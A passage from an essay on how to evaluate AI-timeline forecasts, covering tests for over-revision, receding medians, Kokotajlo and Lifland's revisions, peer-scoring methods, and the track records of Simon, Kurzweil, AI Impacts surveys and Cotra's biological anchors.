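This still proves very little. Someone who stayed at 30% until the event happened would have moved 0.49 in a single step. Because movement can't be negative and should average 0.21, the chance of a total of 0.45 or more could be as high as 0.21 ÷ 0.45, or 47%. Augenblick and Rabin derive a tighter limit, under which a critic could reject one path from 30% at the 5% level only if it moved about 2.5, which would take 28 swings of 30 points. One path also can't show that a forecaster moved too little. If Karl's ten years pass without AGI, his probability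 falls from 65% to zero in small steps with a total movement of 0.05, although he should have expected 0.23.

Many paths are much more informative than one. If a forecaster started at 30% on 100 independent questions and moved 0.45 on each, her total would be 45 instead of the expected 21. Under Augenblick and Rabin's deliberately cautious limit, a rational forecaster has less than a 5% chance of a total above 44.3. Their more powerful test averages the excess over any mixture of questions and starting points. They applied it to a tournament in which more than 3,000 people forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found that the forecasters moved 20% too much on average. People who moved a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so the tendency seems to be lasting. Prices on a large sports betting market moved by about the right amount once Augenblick and Rabin had removed very rapid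 changes.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If AI forecasters are similar, they will revise their dates too much after each new model release and too little after the rare finding that should change their minds.

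Careless reporting can look like overreaction. Suppose a forecaster's belief stays at 30%, but each number she reports is off by about 5 points at random. Each revision then adds 0.005 to her movement on average, so after 42 monthly revisions her movement reaches 0.21, the total expected over the whole question. An accidental rise in one report also tends to be followed by a fall in the next. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that both the movement test and the martingale slope can label a rational agent as overreacting because of such errors.

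### Why a median recedes

This all applies to the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI by the end of 2035. Most AI forecasters instead publish median dates, which change differently over time. With a constant hazard of 10% a year, the chance of no AGI falls to one half after about 6.6 years, since 0.9^6.6 ≈ 0.5. Karl's median is therefore always about 6.6 years away. Each year without AGI moves it a year later, even though he hasn't made a mistake or changed his mind.

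For any other forecast, let F(c) be the probability that she gave to arrival by today's date c. If she has learned only that AGI hasn't arrived, her new median is the date at which her old curve reaches

(1 + F(c)) / 2

This is halfway between F(c) and 100%. The table applies the rule to Karl and to Nora's original forecast.

| No AGI by the end of | Karl's median | Nora's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | Mid-2033 | End of 2030 |
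| 2027 | Mid-2034 | Mid-2033 |
| 2028 | Mid-2035 | End of 2034 |
| 2029 | Mid-2036 | End of 2036 |
| 2030 | Mid-2037 | End of 2040 |

Nora's median moves ten years later over four years. Her first table already implied all of these dates, though a newspaper would probably report that she was backing away from her forecast. The median of a long-tailed forecast moves later quickly because, once the likely early years pass without the event, the remaining probability is spread thinly over later years.

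A critic should compare the new date with the one in the table. If Nora still says 2030 after 2027 passes without AGI, she must have seen something encouraging that year to offset the lack of AGI. If she says 2045, she must have seen something discouraging besides the lack of AGI. If she can't name what she saw, her revision contradicts her own forecast.

A forecaster who has spent ten years saying "50% within two years" may have revised correctly every time. But she gave ten years without the event only a 1 in 32 chance, whereas Karl gave them 35%. The censored log score will penalize her for setting her hazard too high, not for moving her date.

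The same rule gives a benchmark for a real forecast. In August 2026, Kokotajlo forecast when an "Automated Coder" would arrive, meaning AI so useful for coding that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give it up. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts his 10% date at January 2027, his median at November 2027 and his 90% date at April 2030. If 2027 passed with no such system and no other news, his new median would be roughly the first half of 2029. Moving the date by over a year would then follow from his original forecast.

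A critic also can't apply the movement test directly to dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that when someone reports only the average of some quantity, even large swings could be normal. Swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are suspicious if the answer must be 0 or 1, but not if it could be anywhere from −1,000 to 1,000. To judge such swings, a critic has to know how widely the forecaster spread her probability. New information should narrow that spread on average, but it needn't do so every time. AI Futures Project told a reader that its uncertainty should fall over a year in expectation but could easily rise if timelines lengthened, because the probability would then be spread over more years.

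### Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates

Kokotajlo and Lifland's revisions are the best documented in AI forecasting. The table lists some changes in their median dates for AGI, from the AI Futures Project's records.

| Date of revision | Forecaster | Change in median | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2038 to 2035 | Partly, spending time around people with shorter timelines |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2035 to 2032 | Early results from the group's model; unexpectedly high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills |
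| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2027 to 2028 | Mainly an argument by Lifland and Jurkovic |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2032 to 2031 | Two versions of the group's model |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2031 to 2033 | Partly, corrections to the model |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 to end of 2029 | A conversation with the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2033 to 2035 | Early results from a new model |

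Medians make some revisions look larger than they were. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level machine intelligence a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised that to 40%. The group's rough guess is that this 10-point increase moved his median by 20 years, from 2070 to 2050. The median moved so far because much of his probability lay in a long, flat tail.

Lifland's movement was more surprising. In 2021 he gave slightly more than a 10% chance that transformative AI, which he treats as roughly AGI, would arrive by 2036. By mid-2024 his median was 2035, so he must have given AGI by 2036 at least a 50% chance. If his probabilities were rational, the chance of ever going from 10% to 50% was at most one in five, since otherwise his average future probability would have been above 10%. He also moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, from 2060 to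 2031. Years with little news should push a median later, so this run suggests that he was reacting too slowly to the news. But a one-in-five event in one forecaster's record is far from proof, and he then moved his median later twice.

Rapid AI progress doesn't always justify an earlier date. Greenblatt reports in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that the length of task AI could complete had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He still considered progress in 2025 slower than it might have been, because he had seen reasonable arguments for a much larger jump. Kokotajlo broadly agreed when he moved his median to the end of 2029. Both had already allowed for some acceleration, so only a departure from what they expected could change their dates.

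The community medians on Metaculus's two AGI questions are harder to interpret. To test them over 2025 and 2026, a critic would have to ignore the headline dates and check the probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, each month. Even that probability combines the views of a changing group of people. If sceptics stop updating and enthusiasts join, it will rise although nobody has changed their mind. It may also move because users have changed their view of how Metaculus will interpret its criteria.

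### New evidence, a new model or a new event

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier again. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They changed their dates partly because METR had tested new models on tasks of different lengths. Both men now thought the length of task AI could handle was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

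Kokotajlo also changed his assumption about how long a task AI must be able to complete, with 80% success, to count as an Automated Coder. He cut it from three years of human work to one because a new Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had impressed him. This removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. At four months each, that moves his date about six months earlier, a third of the total change. (If the trend speeds up, as the group's model allows, the effect is smaller.) Critics can check the new trend against METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, but the new requirement is Kokotajlo's judgment, because nobody has measured how long a task an Automated Coder needs to complete.

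A forecaster can separate the effect of new evidence from the effect of a changed model by running the old model on the new data before changing anything else. The evidence accounts for the difference between that result and her old date, and the new model accounts for any further difference. Her change may improve the model, but she is also admitting that the old one was wrong, and she should say so even if the date stays the same.

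Changes to the event being forecast are the easiest to miss. Kokotajlo's history includes a November 2020 forecast of the "point of no return" and a November 2023 forecast of the automation of remote jobs, and the group plots both as AGI medians. In August 2026 the group also began conditioning its forecasts on the fastest feasible progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that the group's earlier documents had implied the authors were allowing for slowdowns, though some of them had explicitly assumed the opposite. An author who had been allowing for slowdowns would have to move his date earlier even if he had learned nothing new about AI.

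In November the group changed its main milestone from the Automated Coder to the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo's new forecast was that the superhuman researcher would probably arrive in 2027, whereas in August he gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Readers might miss this change if they compared the new forecast with his August median for the Automated Coder, which was November 2027. Lifland moved further, from about 2030 to 2027, according to a statement quoted in thezvi's blog post *Quickly, There's No Time*.

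The main reason for these changes was METR's report on how fast AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It is new evidence, but outsiders can't check how strong it is. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data as proprietary.

The same blogger complains that many people were only correcting their earlier failure to update, and argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who made a major update because of the report had previously made a mistake. This is wrong as a general rule, because a forecaster who gives something a 4% chance should change her mind a lot if it happens, and that doesn't make the 4% a mistake. The better argument is that the information was already public. Six weeks before the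 report, Anthropic had itself estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If that estimate was credible, a reader could have predicted in October which way the forecasters would move in November, and a rational forecaster's revisions shouldn't be predictable. Critics who expect such a revision should publish their prediction before it happens.

### Answers that have to fit together

A critic can also compare answers that a forecaster gives on the same day. The probability of AGI by 2032 can't be lower than the probability of AGI by 2030, because if AGI arrives by 2030, it has also arrived by 2032. Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to AGI by 2030 and 25% to AGI by 2032, and will trade at those prices. A critic sells her a ticket for 30 cents that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and buys one from her for 25 cents that pays $1 if it arrives by 2032. He makes at least 5 cents whatever happens, because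 whenever he has to pay her $1, she has to pay him $1 too.

Similar checks can tie a distant forecast to a nearer one. Redwood Research worked out what progress AI would have to make along the way for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 to be likely, and wished the company had made intermediate predictions of its own. Such predictions would constrain a forecaster. Suppose she gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving in 2028, and puts the chance of some milestone by the end of 2027 at 90% if AGI does arrive that year and 20% if it doesn't.

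If 2027 ends without the milestone, Bayes' theorem gives

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 11%

Given her earlier numbers, the forecaster should drop from 50% to 11%. If she drops only to 40%, she has either learned something else or never believed one of those numbers.

This works only when logic or the forecaster's own statements connect the questions. As Epoch AI noted, a sceptic can expect both high benchmark scores and a late AGI without contradiction. Metaculus's two AGI questions are only loosely linked, because a system could meet the harder set of criteria without having played *Montezuma's Revenge*. Different people may also answer each question, so the community's answers could contradict each other even if every member's were consistent.

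Forecasters can also achieve consistency too easily. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that three methods of forecasting the Automated Coder, based on task length, coding speed and company revenue, gave him nearly the same date, but he had guessed the inputs to all three himself. The group acknowledges that it may have been unconsciously biased towards its existing views, and that Lifland had seen the results of a simplified version of one method before he chose his inputs for it. Some forecasters have trouble being consistent. A commenter on *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then checked his numbers and found that this wasn't accurate. He admitted that his views "aren't that stable on reflection".

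### Scoring forecasters against each other

If a forecast can't be checked against the outcome for decades, it can be scored against other forecasts instead. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters into separate groups and reward each person for predicting another group's median answer. A forecaster who thinks the other group is careful and well informed should predict that its answer will match her own best guess about the truth.

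The researchers tested this on questions that would resolve within weeks, about matters such as COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. After exclusions, 1,284 people took part. The researchers had used a consistency check to drop 72 people whose answers were logically impossible, such as a 5th percentile above the 25th. They told one group that the most accurate forecasters would win $100, and another that the prizes would go to those closest to a panel of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in an earlier tournament. The control group's prizes went to people drawn at random.

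| Group | Median error of middle forecasts | Median error of all five forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Scored on accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Scored on closeness to superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

The errors are on a standardised scale where lower is better. On the middle forecasts, the two groups with an incentive did equally well and clearly beat the control group. When the researchers also counted the outer points of each person's distribution, the group with reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the group scored on accuracy.

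This is encouraging, but AGI is a much harder case. The superforecasters in the experiment were competing for accuracy on questions that would soon resolve, so the people trying to match them were predicting forecasts that would be checked against real outcomes. A panel forecasting AGI would have no more access to the answer than the people trying to predict the panel's forecasts.

Karger and colleagues explain how such a group could go wrong. Three people might forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if they all agree. They could all say zero without doing any work, and none of them would gain by changing her answer alone. If one of them always works hard, and the others know this and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, they have to do the work too. But expecting careful work to lead everyone to the same number assumes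 the agreement that AI forecasters lack.

The rule also gives a forecaster a reason to ignore an obscure article she has read if she thinks the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large groups. If each of 50 people independently has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is only 0.5%. But large groups don't help a forecaster whose disagreement comes from judgment. If she expects AGI in 2045 and thinks the other panel will say 2032, the rule rewards her for saying 2032.

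Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, is designed to avoid rewarding conformity. Each person answers a question and also predicts how the others will answer, and an answer scores well if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of a panel say that AGI will arrive by 2035, but the panel's average prediction was 20%. That answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or +0.41, and the opposite answer scores ln(0.70/0.80), or −0.13. People treat their own opinion as a clue to what others think, so those who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than other people do. Respondents therefore score best by answering honestly, under certain assumptions about what they believe about one another. According to Karger and colleagues' review of earlier work, the method made people more honest in online surveys.

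But if a whole panel of honest forecasters has misread the same METR chart, reciprocal scoring will reward them for matching each other's mistake, and the truth serum will reward them for sincerely believing it. AI forecasters are particularly prone to this because they learn so much from one another. Kokotajlo changed his median after an argument from Lifland and Jurkovic, and again after talking to Greenblatt, while Lifland shortened his partly because of the people he spent time with. A panel of people who influence each other this much could agree closely and still contain only two or three independent opinions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes scores of this kind as a supplement to objective accuracy, so a panel on AGI would also have to answer questions that resolve soon enough to reveal a shared mistake.

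## How long-range expert predictions have turned out

Researchers have predicted human-level AI since the 1950s, and the earliest deadlines passed decades ago. Critics of today's forecasts often cite these early predictions as failures, and some of them did fail. But few early forecasters gave probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier or log score for most of their forecasts, and judgments of their accuracy depend heavily on who makes them.

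### Simon's ten-year deadlines

In 1957 Herbert Simon told a meeting of operations researchers what computers would do within ten years. Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, had recently written a program with Allen Newell that could prove simple theorems in logic. Four decades later a computer scientist asked him for the source of his famous prediction about chess. Simon (1998) replied that there had been four predictions, and advised him to read the whole article that he and Newell had published in 1958. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes from it. Three of the predictions were about what a computer would do:

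| Within ten years, a computer will | By the end of 1967 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Be the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competing | No | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| Discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem | No, on most readings | A program proved the Robbins conjecture in 1996, but a person had posed it |
| Write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Depends on the critics | Still depends on the critics |

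The fourth was that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of statements about them, which they did not.

Only the chess prediction is easy to score. Simon made an exception in case the rules barred computers, but he couldn't have used it, because no program in 1967 came close to the champion. The music prediction is almost impossible to score. In the same speech, Simon mentioned a computer in Illinois that already composed music and said a competent judge had found the results aesthetically interesting, so a generous critic could have called the prediction nearly true the day he made it.

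Simon predicted in 1957 that a machine would be chess champion within ten years, and he missed that deadline by thirty years. The defence that he was only "off on timing" has a little merit, since plenty of people then doubted that a machine would ever be champion, but the deadline was part of his forecast. *ComputerChess History* says the early optimists underestimated how complex human thought is and how hard it would be to model. That can't be the whole explanation, because Deep Blue won mostly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which is not how people play.

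In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be able, within twenty years, to do any work a man can do. This is close to what forecasters now mean by AGI, and nothing like it existed by 1985. His wording was loose, but the prediction was wrong on any reasonable reading of "any work."

### What his contemporaries expected

Simon's predictions are famous partly because they were so bold. People rarely quote the survey of several dozen computer scientists that the British AI researcher Donald Michie published in 1973, in which most respondents correctly predicted that human-level AI would still not exist in 2014.

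How much credit the respondents deserve depends on how sure they were. Suppose a typical respondent gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2014, and an enthusiast who agreed with Simon gave it 95%. It didn't arrive, an outcome to which the respondent had given 70% and the enthusiast 5%, so the evidence favours the respondent by 14 to 1. But someone who thought human-level AI was impossible would have done better than either of them, so the result doesn't show whether the respondents understood what was coming after 2014.

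Michie's survey also gives some reason to doubt that AI researchers have always been too optimistic. About ten times as many people answered it as made the surviving public predictions from before 1980, so the well-known optimists may have been unusual even then.

### Ninety-five predictions

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) is the best-known study of a large set of such predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had collected statements about the future of AI for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and 95 of them gave a usable date. Armstrong and Sotala turned each of these into a single year for human-level AI. They took the middle of any range, and if someone gave a date only for a weaker or stronger kind of AI, they used that date without adjusting it. They also counted Michie's whole survey as one prediction, so its dozens of computer scientists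 together had the same weight as one individual forecaster.

"How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To" reports that experts contradicted one another a great deal, and that the most common prediction put AI 15 to 25 years away. It also concludes that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, showed that the comparison between experts and non-experts was mistaken. She traced the mistake to an error in how Armstrong and Sotala had built and interpreted a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace leads, later corrected the data, and the corrected version does show differences between groups. According to AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, researchers who work specifically on general intelligence appear more optimistic than other AI researchers,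 and people who make public statements predict earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. The predictor's age makes almost no difference (the correlation is −0.017), which counts against the old joke that futurists always expect AI to arrive just before they die.

Even if the original finding had been correct, it would not have shown that experts lack special knowledge. Most non-experts get their ideas about AI from experts, directly or through journalists, so both groups could be well informed and name similar dates.

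AI Impacts' *Update on all the AI predictions* (Grace, 2015) plots predictions that AI will probably come after some year separately from predictions that it will probably come before some year. This works better than recording a single year, because someone who says "not before 2050" has given an early limit, and treating 2050 as his best guess makes him sound more optimistic than he is.

### Why "always twenty years away" is not an error rate

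Measuring how accurate forecasts were requires comparing them with what happened and with what someone else expected. A list of predicted dates isn't enough, though many people have concluded from Armstrong and Sotala's work that AI is always twenty years away and that current forecasts must therefore be worthless.

A forecaster can have good reasons for always saying twenty years. If she thinks the hazard is a constant 3.4% a year, her median will always be about twenty years away, just as Karl's was always 6.6 years away. Suppose people had believed this ever since 1956. They gave the next 70 years without human-level AI a chance of

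0.966⁷⁰ ≈ 9%

which is unlikely, though much less damning than the joke suggests. A rival who put the hazard at 1% a year gave the same outcome 49%, and would lead them by between 5 and 6 to 1. Seventy years of failed prophecy, on this way of counting, amount to about as much evidence as one event that one forecaster called 10% likely and another called 55%.

Critics also point out that every prediction of human-level AI whose date has passed was wrong. Until human-level AI arrives, this will be true however well informed the forecasters were, because every predicted date that passes before then counts as a failure. The failures therefore show only that human-level AI has not arrived yet.

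The similarity between failed predictions and current ones is harder to interpret. Predictions of short timelines can fail sooner, so failed predictions should look more optimistic than predictions in general. Suppose that in 1980 fifty people said AI was 20 years away and another fifty, with the same knowledge, said 80 years. By 2012 only the first fifty could have failed. The failed predictions would average 20 years, while the whole set would average 50.

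In the actual dataset, both groups centre on about twenty years. Surprisingly, AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* treats this similarity as evidence that the older predictions came from a different distribution than the newer ones. If the old methods were bad, that difference would be a reason to trust the new ones more. But when AI Impacts directly compared predictions made before and after 2000, it found them fairly similar, which it counts as "some mark against current methods". Public predictions from before 1980 were more optimistic, but there are only six of them.

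### Kurzweil's marks

Ray Kurzweil's predictions are easier to check because he made many and dated them. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described what the world would be like in 2009, 2019 and later years. In 2010 he assessed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and judged 86% correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong then asked volunteers to assess the 2009 predictions independently, and they judged about half right and half wrong.

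Kurzweil had an obvious interest in giving himself a high mark, but a commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* points out that some of the gap between his mark and the assessors' could have other causes. If Kurzweil expressed himself badly, assessors would have marked a claim he never meant to make. Such misunderstandings lower his mark more often than they raise it, because most claims about the future picked at random are false. Whether a reader calls a vague prediction basically true also depends on how charitable the reader is. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* also found his predictions difficult to score.

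Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 on a larger scale. He split Kurzweil's text into 105 statements and sent them out in random order, so that volunteers who gave up early would not all skip the same ones. Of the 46 people who signed up, 34 sent back marks and 24 marked every statement, which made about 3,000 judgements in all. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results:

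| Mark | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 12% |
| Weakly true | 12% |
| Cannot decide | 10% |
| Weakly false | 15% |
| False | 52% |

This procedure is much better than letting a forecaster mark his own predictions, but it has weaknesses. The volunteers knew whose predictions they were marking, and they came from an online community with strong opinions about AI. Some statements also made little sense once Armstrong had taken them out of the book. One begins "The issue is complicated by", and *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* includes a question about whether the statement refers to employees who shirk.

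The 105 statements were also far from independent. Kurzweil expected convincing virtual reality by 2019, with three-dimensional telephone calls that could fool people about who was in the room and artificial touch that covered the whole body. His one mistake about this technology made many of the statements wrong, and one correct prediction about cheap portable computers could likewise have made several right.

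The biggest gap in both gradings is that Kurzweil gave no probabilities and the volunteers had no rival to compare him with. If we leave out the undecided marks and count the weak ones in full, about 26% of his predictions came true. If he meant that each prediction was 80% likely, his Brier score would be 0.48, worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50% to everything. But if he meant only that each development was more likely than other people thought, 26% could be a good record. A critic who gave each prediction a 5% chance in 1999 would have been too sceptical.

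The results of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 are weak evidence about his best-known forecast, that machines will reach human-level intelligence by 2029. Misjudging the market for headsets is a different mistake from misjudging the progress of software. The two might share a cause, such as a habit of assuming that people will buy whatever engineers can build, but human-level AI could be developed even if nobody bought it.

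### Four surveys of AI researchers

The AI Impacts surveys avoid several of these problems. Researchers answer with probabilities, and AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at certain leading venues, so the sample doesn't depend on who likes making public predictions. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the questions have stayed almost identical since 2016.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | 50% date for high-level machine intelligence | 50% date for full automation of labour |
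|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

For the last survey, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. Portfolio reports that 1,580 replies remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. AI Impacts presents the results in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, under a title that describes AI as "sooner than we thought".

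A response rate of 10% would be a serious problem if people's views on AI affected whether they replied. AI Impacts keeps the invitation vague to avoid attracting people who worry about extinction, and pays respondents about $50 each. In 2023 it also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia were 16% less likely to answer than average, and those who did answer expected high-level machine intelligence earlier than others. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Both gaps probably make the survey's dates somewhat too late, if people at those companies expect AI sooner than academics do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that people who choose to work on AI are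 more optimistic about it than they should be.

The results of AI Impacts' surveys depend more on how it phrases the questions and combines the answers than on who replies. Adamczewski showed that people asked for years expect AI much earlier than people asked for probabilities. The method of combining answers also changes the result. In the 2016 survey, the median individual answer put a 50% chance of full automation 100 years away, while the combined curve in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* put it 122 years away. Adamczewski would rather not have a single year in headlines. His summary of the 2023 survey pools the answers about tasks and occupations, and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

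Nobody can say yet whether 2042 or 2061 was the better median forecast. The 2016 respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving within nine years, and so a 90% chance of not arriving by the end of 2025. Even someone who was certain that it wouldn't arrive by then would have given that outcome only 1.1 times the probability they did.

The median forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved 19 years earlier between the first survey and the last. After a decade without such a system, it should have moved slightly later unless researchers had learned something encouraging. Most of the change came between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT appeared, but AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six in 2023, so the two surveys did not sample the same population.

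The size of the jump is also odd because the 50% dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only about one year earlier on average between those two surveys, and the dates for 11 of them moved later. The date for high-level machine intelligence moved more than a decade earlier, and the date for full automation moved 48 years earlier. Respondents may have decided that the last few difficult tasks would be automated sooner than they had thought. But part of the jump may only reflect a flat tail, which also exaggerated Kokotajlo's revision in 2020.

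### Which tasks came early

The forecasts for narrower tasks have earlier dates, so some can already be checked. The next table shows five of these tasks from the 2016 survey, with the year by which the respondents as a group gave each a 50% chance of being achieved.

| Task | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write simple, readable Python code for jobs such as sorting a list | 2024 | Language models could do this by 2022 |
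| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by 2023 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam, an American university maths contest | 2050 | In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best human scored 90 |
| Beat the best players at the video game *StarCraft II* | 2022 | DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of players in 2019, but did not show that it could reliably beat the very best |
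| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop worker | 2022 | A leading research robot that year took up to two minutes per garment |

The researchers predicted that AI would master the Putnam math competition about 25 years later than it did, and they expected robots to handle laundry too soon. AI has mostly managed tasks that need only text or code earlier than predicted, while progress on tasks for robots has been slower than predicted.

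Five tasks are too few to judge the survey's forecasts by, especially as these are among the easiest to check. Because the survey asked about feasibility, DeepSeek's success on the Putnam is enough to show that the task can be done, but one robot's slowness with laundry doesn't prove the respondents wrong.

The Putnam result also has problems. DeepSeek reported it for its own model, the model used far more computing time than a student could match in effort, and the exam had been public for nearly a year. Even if a stricter judge would have counted the milestone as reached a year or two later, the median forecast was still more than two decades too late.

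The 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, added some new tasks. Respondents gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and fine-tune a language model by itself, and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a popular musician's new one. AI agents could do at least the first two in some form by late 2026. But a payment site that works in a demonstration differs from one that a bank would trust, and whether doing a task "in some form" counts is the kind of judgement that Kurzweil and his assessors disagreed about. On shorter-range questions, Todd (2026) also judges in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI experts expected slower progress than there was.

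### Biological anchors

Surveys collect people's conclusions without their reasons, so when a predicted date turns out wrong, we can't see which belief was wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, studied five well-known predictions, including Kurzweil's, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement. Five famous predictions are a poor sample, because bold predictions are more likely to become famous. But models do have the advantage that critics can check their parts before the predicted date arrives.

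Ajeya Cotra built the most detailed such model for AI timelines in 2020, when she worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. She estimated when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, which would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Let R be the computation that training would require with the methods of 2020, and C(t) the computation that the biggest spender could buy in year t, adjusted for better algorithms. Leaving aside some probability that none of her estimates of R was right, the forecast is

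F(t) = P(R ≤ C(t))

Nobody knows R, so Cotra based her estimates of it on biology, which is why people call the report "biological anchors". The lowest estimate was the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation done by nervous systems over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹. She put most of her probability on figures in between, based on training a neural network roughly the size of a brain. C(t) grows as chips get cheaper, budgets rise and algorithms improve. Her median forecast was about 2050.

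The absence of transformative AI in the early 2020s hardly tests that date, because Cotra gave little probability to its arriving so soon. Her inputs are easier to check. By 2023, companies had already used more than 10²⁴ operations in a single training run, and transformative AI did not follow. This is evidence against a literal reading of the lowest anchor, but Cotra gave that anchor only a 5% weight and expected it to need adjusting upwards.

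The rate of algorithmic progress is a bigger problem for the model. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a task every two to three years. Epoch AI later estimated a halving time of about eight months for language models between 2012 and 2023. Closing a 1,000-fold shortfall in computing power through algorithms alone takes ten halvings, which is 25 years at two and a half years each but less than seven years at eight months each. Epoch measured how well models predict text, and progress on that may not carry over to the skills that transformative AI would need. Still, someone who accepted the rest of the model and corrected this input would have had to expect transformative AI much sooner.

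In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from about 15% to 35%. One reason was that she now thought automating AI research might be enough to start the transformation, so she was partly forecasting an event that would take less to reach. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, the later forecast will have given that outcome 2.3 times the probability the earlier one did; if it doesn't, the earlier forecast will have given the outcome 1.3 times the probability the later one did. Neither result would be strong evidence about whether she was right to revise, and the corrected halving time is already better evidence that her first median was too late.

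Cotra now works at METR, and in November 2026 Mother Jones quoted her view that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. She was describing what a simple reading of the evidence would imply, so a critic who counts the remark as a third forecast would be attributing to her a prediction she didn't make. Armstrong and Sotala made a similar mistake when they used a date for one kind of AI as a date for another.

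### Correcting for past errors

This record does not give a reliable correction factor for expert forecasts. Simon said that a computer would be chess champion in ten years, and it took forty, so multiplying by four would have corrected his forecast. In 2016, the same rule would have turned the researchers' 34 years for the Putnam into 135, when the right correction was to divide by almost four. Chess and the Putnam are also two of the clearest cases in the record. For most of the others, people still disagree about whether the prediction came true.

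The errors suggest that a narrow range for a distant AI milestone is probably too narrow, whether the forecaster expects it early or late. They don't show how much wider it should be. To measure that, a scorer would need many forecasters who stated their ranges in advance and whose questions have since resolved, and almost nobody recorded such a forecast before 2016. In its FAQ, AI Impacts calls its own numbers rough estimates and says there is "little reason to think these forecasts are highly reliable".

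## How short-range AI forecasts have turned out

Since 2021, several groups have asked forecasters for probabilities or ranges for AI one to four years ahead, so scorers don't have to guess how confident these forecasters were, as they do with Simon and Kurzweil. The forecasters have already found out how they did, whereas nobody will know for decades whether AI Impacts' respondents were right about full automation.

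### A contest over test scores

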